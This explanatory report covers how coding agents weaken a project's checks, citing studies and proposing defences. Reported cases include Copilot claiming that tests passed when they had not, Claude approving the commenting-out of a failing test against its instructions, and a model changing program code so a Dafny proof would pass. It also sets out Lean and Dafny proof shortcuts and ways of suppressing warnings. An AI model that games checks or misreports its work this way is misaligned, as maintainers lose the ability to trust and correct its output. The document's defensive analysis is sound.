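Projects skip review more often for some kinds of change than for others. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found no review for 69 percent of agents' test changes, 41 percent of their refactorings and 25 percent of their bug fixes. Reviewing tests less often is a reasonable use of limited review time if new tests can do little harm. But a change to a test can also weaken a check that later changes depend on.

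### Checks that don't run, or run late

Some agent changes reach a project without any automated check. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 6,337 pull requests, each assigned to an agent and later merged by the same developer. Occasional contributors merged 19.1 percent of theirs without any check having run, and another 20.0 percent after checks ran but didn't all succeed. For a project's main developers, the figures were 11.2 and 16.5 percent. In one case, Copilot wrote that all the tests were passing when they weren't. After several more attempts, the developer merged the change with two checks still failing.

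The data ends in August 2025 and includes no comparison with changes that people wrote themselves. Some of the repositories may have had no checks to run. The published shares don't account for about a fifth of the pull requests.

Other projects run the check later. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes a setup in which AI reviews of security and data handling run less often than the other checks. This saves machine time but makes faults harder to trace. At 1,000 commits an hour, a nightly analysis must cover 24,000 new commits. Finding the one that introduced a fault can take 15 more runs, even if each run halves the number of candidates. Facebook's experience with Infer also suggests that people ignore overnight reports, though a project could assign an agent to work through them.

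There seems to be no published count of how often projects have moved checks to a nightly run or cut rules because of agents.

A project might instead ask an agent to review each change, but the agent may make unnecessary edits that also need checking. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), three Claude models had to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Working alone, they changed the code in 66 of 75 runs, and in five of those the strongest model deleted the new feature. When they could use an external checker, which reported nothing to fix, they left the code unchanged in all 75 runs.

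Agents can also change the configuration files that determine which checks run. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) recommends turning off automatic merging for any pull request that touches these files. Written instructions aren't enough for this. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents usually ran an extra verification step when told to, especially after a reminder that named the rule, but every agent tested failed to enforce rules that required a person's approval. Such rules need a mechanism the agent can't override, such as a required review before merging.

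### Suppressed warnings

Most analysers let a programmer silence a warning with a comment in the code, which is the right response to a false alarm. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether a warning is real, then either fixes the code or suppresses the warning. SonarQube, the analyser it uses, accepts either a comment that silences all warnings on one line or an annotation that silences one rule throughout a class. The annotation also applies to code that someone adds to the class later, so the agent is instructed to prefer the comment.

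A suppression can still remain in place after the reason for it is gone. In the message-reading program, a rule might flag `allocate(size)` because the size comes from a message. An agent could reasonably suppress that warning because `readLength` caps the size at 4096. If a later edit deletes the cap, the warning becomes correct, but nobody sees it.

TypeScript's `@ts-expect-error` comment is a safer way to suppress type errors because it causes an error itself once the line has nothing left to suppress. *AgenticTyper* (2026) uses it in a system that adds types to old JavaScript projects. When an agent can't fix a type error without changing the program's behaviour, it inserts this comment and marks likely bugs for a person to review. After each edit, the system also compares the JavaScript that the old and new versions produce and alerts the agent to any difference.

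An agent can relax a rule instead of suppressing its warnings. The agent in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* often raised the limit on function complexity, but it suggested good simplifications when the developer pressed it. Raising a limit hides less than suppressing the warning does, because the warning returns if the function exceeds the new limit. This account covers one developer's experience on one project and gives no counts.

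Suppressed warnings can also disappear from later scans. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes a Cisco tool, built on the analyser Semgrep, that reports the dangerous line `return eval(data)` but not the same line followed by the comment `# nosemgrep`. Its reports don't list or count the suppressed findings. Semgrep has an option to ignore these comments, so a project could run a scheduled scan with that option and review the extra findings.

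There seems to be no large count of how often agents suppress warnings. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) runs three analysers on the code before and after each AI-written commit and compares the warnings. This method could produce such a count, but it would treat a silenced warning as a fixed one unless the analysers ignore suppression comments.

### Missing and disabled tests

Agents don't seem to delete tests more often than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which pull requests with agent involvement more often added tests, while pull requests by humans alone more often modified or deleted them. That comparison classified whole test files, so it couldn't detect when an agent disabled a single test or removed one condition within a file. No one seems to have published a count of those smaller edits.

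*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) studied 4,882 agent pull requests in Java and Python. When agents changed code that already had tests, they also changed the tests in only 49.6 percent of cases. The existing tests may have been enough for many of the remaining cases. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the new tests increased coverage (the share of the changed code that tests run) in 35.9 percent of the Java cases and 22.5 percent of the Python ones.

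In a role-play test from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a simulated colleague pressed Claude Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a failing test. Claude refused because the project had no other tests. The colleague then proposed commenting out just the failing line, and Claude approved, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. A single run is not enough to tell how common this is, but it suggests that a project should look for removed lines within tests as well as deleted test files.

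### Gaps in proofs

When a proof breaks, an agent can make the error message disappear without repairing the proof. Suppose an edit breaks the lemma that `readLength` returns at most 4096. These are three shortcuts in Lean:

```
-- 1. Leave a placeholder instead of a proof
theorem readLength_le (b0 b1 : Nat) :
    readLength b0 b1 ≤ 4096 := by sorry

-- 2. Declare the claim true
axiom cap_holds (b0 b1 : Nat) : readLength b0 b1 ≤ 4096

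-- 3. Assume it in the theorem that needs it
theorem load_ok (b0 b1 : Nat) (h : readLength b0 b1 ≤ 4096) :
    readLength b0 b1 ≤ 8192 := by omega
```

Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms, `#print axioms`, shows the placeholder as `sorryAx` and the added axiom as `cap_holds`. Rocq's similar command, `Print Assumptions`, also lists lemmas left unproved with `Admitted`. These commands are more reliable than searching a file for the word `sorry`, because they also find placeholders in imported files. An unwanted axiom can do more damage than a missing proof. If the edit had deleted the cap, `cap_holds` would be false, and Lean could prove anything from the contradiction.

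The third shortcut doesn't appear in the list of axioms. `load_ok` is a true theorem with a complete proof, but it now applies only when someone has shown that the result is at most 4096. Any other proof that uses the theorem has to prove that condition, which exposes the gap. If `load_ok` is the project's final theorem, the condition may never be proved. To catch this, a tool has to compare the theorem's statement with the version that people approved.

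Dafny has equivalents of all three. An `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, and an extra precondition requires callers to prove the condition instead. The command `dafny audit` lists assumptions that the verifier hasn't checked, but changes to contracts still need review.

An agent can also replace a proof with a bounded check, which covers only inputs or loops up to a certain size. Suppose a function loads every message in a queue and keeps them all in memory, using a buffer of up to 4096 bytes for each message from a pool of 8192 bytes. A check of every queue with up to two messages would pass, but three messages can need 12,288 bytes and crash the program. Some bounded checkers can add a test that fails if a loop might run more times than the limit. Without that test, the limit has to appear next to the result, or people may mistake the check for a proof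 about all inputs.

No repository study seems to have counted how often agents leave any of these gaps in real projects.

### DafnyPro and code changed to fit the proof

An agent can also make a proof pass by changing the program. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a language model had to add loop invariants to a Dafny program without changing the program's behavior. The model changed the assignment before the loop from `b := a + 1` to `b := a`, so any proof it produced would be about a different program.

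DafnyPro guards against this in four steps:

1. It uses Dafny's own parser to read the model's version.
2. It removes the annotations that the model added, such as invariants and assertions.
3. It compares the rest with the original program and rejects the attempt if they differ.
4. It runs the verifier only on versions that pass the comparison.

Using the parser matters because simpler ways of removing annotations can damage the code. In DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs for testing such systems, earlier methods left 70 programs that didn't compile. Banerjee and colleagues also say that some published success rates were too high because weaker checks missed changes to the code.

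DafnyPro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet proved 86 percent of the programs in DafnyBench in up to ten attempts each, 16 percentage points more than the baseline. Most of that gain came from giving the model general proof hints and removing unneeded invariants. The comparison step can't account for it, since that step only rejects attempts. Banerjee and colleagues don't report how often the model tried to change the code, and a much newer model might do so more or less often.

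The comparison works only if it treats an added `assume` as a change. If it removed assumptions along with the other annotations, a model could assume the result it was supposed to prove and still pass.

In a live project, the code is supposed to change, so a tool can't check it simply by comparing it with last week's version. One solution is to split each task into two stages. In the first, an agent edits the code, and the project tests or reviews the edit. In the second, the code is frozen while an agent repairs the proof. If the repair shows that the code is wrong, the task returns to the first stage, where any change in behaviour gets the usual checks.

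### Fingerprints for specifications

A project can protect its specifications in a similar way by storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each approved specification where agents can't change it. If a specification's current hash differs from the stored one, the merge waits for a person to review the change. The hash should ignore comments and spacing, as Dafny's checksums do.

Hashing only the theorem's text isn't enough. Take this example:

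```
def poolSize : Nat := 8192

theorem load_fits (b0 b1 : Nat) :
    readLength b0 b1 ≤ poolSize
```

An agent could delete the cap in `readLength` and raise `poolSize` to 65,536. The theorem would be true again and its text would be the same, but the real pool would still hold 8192 bytes. The fingerprint therefore has to include the definitions that give the specification its meaning:

fingerprint = hash(statement, fingerprints of the specification's definitions)

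The theorem also mentions `readLength`, which is part of the program and should be free to change. So the project has to decide which definitions belong to the specification and which to the code. In this example, `poolSize` belongs to the specification.

A changed fingerprint doesn't show whether the new specification is weaker. If a postcondition changes from "at most 4096" to "at most 2000", it has become stricter, and a tool could accept the change automatically after proving that the new version implies the old one. If the limit rose to 6000 instead, that proof would fail and a person would review the change.

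### Proofs about code that has moved on

Axiom lists and fingerprints can't show whether a proof describes the program that people run. When the proof is about a separate model, as with Cedar, editing the real code leaves every theorem valid. Like the mixed answers described earlier, the result looks current even when part of it is out of date.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the formal verification company Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the main difficulty has moved from finding proofs to choosing models and specifications. If an LLM writes the model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the model or the specification, both can be wrong without the proof checker reporting an error.

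In one test, Claude had to write a specification of how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. The result passed every check, but it was close to the published description of the general method and had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but about 46 percent for matching the real system.

Their other example concerns the theorem's statement. An AI tool had to translate into Lean a deliberately wrong step in an argument, which claimed that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45. The tool declared `x` to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Because the condition is never true, Lean can prove that the false conclusion follows from it.

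These mismatches exist from the start, but edits can also make an accurate model wrong. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translation from code to model. A project can rerun the translation after each edit, and any fault in a translation rule needs only one fix. For models written by hand or by AI, they suggest running the model and the program on the same random inputs, as Amazon does for Cedar. A project could also store a fingerprint of the source code with each model. If the source changed, the project would treat the proofs as out of date until someone updated or retested the model.

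Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that nobody needs to read a proof, but people still have to examine the definitions, the model of the system and the prover itself. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. Well-known verified systems had bugs even though they went through extensive peer review and other researchers built on them. Keles argues that the new volume strains this kind of scrutiny, and would replace the phrase "formally verified software" with the names of the properties proved about a particular program.

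Keles is more optimistic about proofs of compiled programs, which don't require a model of each programming language. It is also easier to notice when these proofs are out of date, because a proof about one compiled file doesn't automatically apply to the next. But they still depend on descriptions of the processor and the operating system.

### PROOF: specifications that change with the code

*From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes PROOF, a system meant to keep specifications current by making every change through them. The specifications are in natural language, so neither an SMT solver nor a proof assistant can check them, and despite its name, PROOF produces no mathematical proofs.

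A language model writes a structured description of each function. The description covers what the function does, its inputs and outputs, the functions it calls, the data it changes and the errors it handles. To test the descriptions, a model rebuilds the whole program from them without seeing the original code. The system then runs the project's existing tests on the rebuilt program and repairs it in up to two rounds. The fidelity score is the share of the original program's passing tests that the rebuilt program also passes.

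| Project | Lines of code | Fidelity before repairs | Fidelity after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | 9,502 | 84.9% | 100% |
| Seaborn | 29,224 | 83.5% | 100% |
| Pytest | 37,770 | 0% | 96.8% |

A few faults in how Pytest's parts connect can make all the tests fail, so its score of zero doesn't mean that every function was wrong. Even with a perfect score, the two programs can still differ in ways that no test covers.

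To change a program, a developer describes the new behaviour. PROOF finds the affected descriptions and proposes edits to them, and the developer approves the text before a model changes the code. Zhang and colleagues expect small mismatches to build up over many updates, and they propose a way to measure them:

drift = fidelity of a newly written specification − fidelity of the current one

The paper doesn't report an experiment with successive updates, so we don't know how quickly the specifications would drift. The measurement uses too many tokens to repeat after every edit. For Seaborn, writing the specification took 4.3 million tokens and rebuilding the program took 5.5 million. One measurement needs a new specification and two rebuilt programs, or about 15 million tokens.

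If the drift is too large, the developer can replace the old specification with a new one. This makes the specification match the code again, but it can also erase a requirement. Suppose someone deletes the cap in `readLength` by mistake. The old specification still limits the result to 4096, but a new one written from the faulty code would allow results up to 65,535 and so record the mistake as intended behaviour.

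### What does skipping cost?

Much of the supposed harm from skipped checks is still unproven. None of the review studies above compared the number of faults in reviewed and unreviewed changes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that projects removed functions and other named pieces of code after a median of 3 days when agents had added them and 34 days when people had. Some of the removals of agents' code may have corrected faults that a check would have caught, while others may only reflect how quickly agents rewrite their own work.

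The harm from leaving faults in place is better established. The main evidence is *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which took 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agents' own. The task, agent and tests were the same both times.

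The study covered five coding systems, each with two language models, and 1,996 pairs of attempts. Agents' completion rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. The gap widened from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. The table uses a stricter measure, which also requires the tests for all earlier tasks to pass.

| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from the agent's code |
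|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Almost all of the drop in performance came from code that already failed earlier tests. Part of the difference in the first row is automatic, because an old failure counts against the agent until someone repairs it. But those failures also made the new work harder. Even judged on the new task alone, agents did 7.6 points worse on this code. When their earlier code passed all its tests, they did about as well as when they started from the developers' code.

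The experiment shows what can happen when nobody finds a fault, but it doesn't measure deliberate skipping, because the agents couldn't see these tests. In 28 percent of the cases with earlier failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the missing work caused the failure. Cursor let its agents commit code with errors because it expected other agents to fix them soon afterwards, but in this experiment agents rarely repaired faults that no error message pointed to. One agent split some text into lines incorrectly in its first task, then copied the faulty method into its second.

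Earlier tests can miss problems that only later code exposes. In another case, a developer made a Python 2 function name work throughout a file under Python 3, while the agent replaced the name only where its task required. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. Later code from the project's history used the old name elsewhere in the file, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task then failed because the name was undefined in the agent's version. Ordinary Python static analysers report undefined names, so running one when that code arrived would probably have caught the problem before the agent began its third task.
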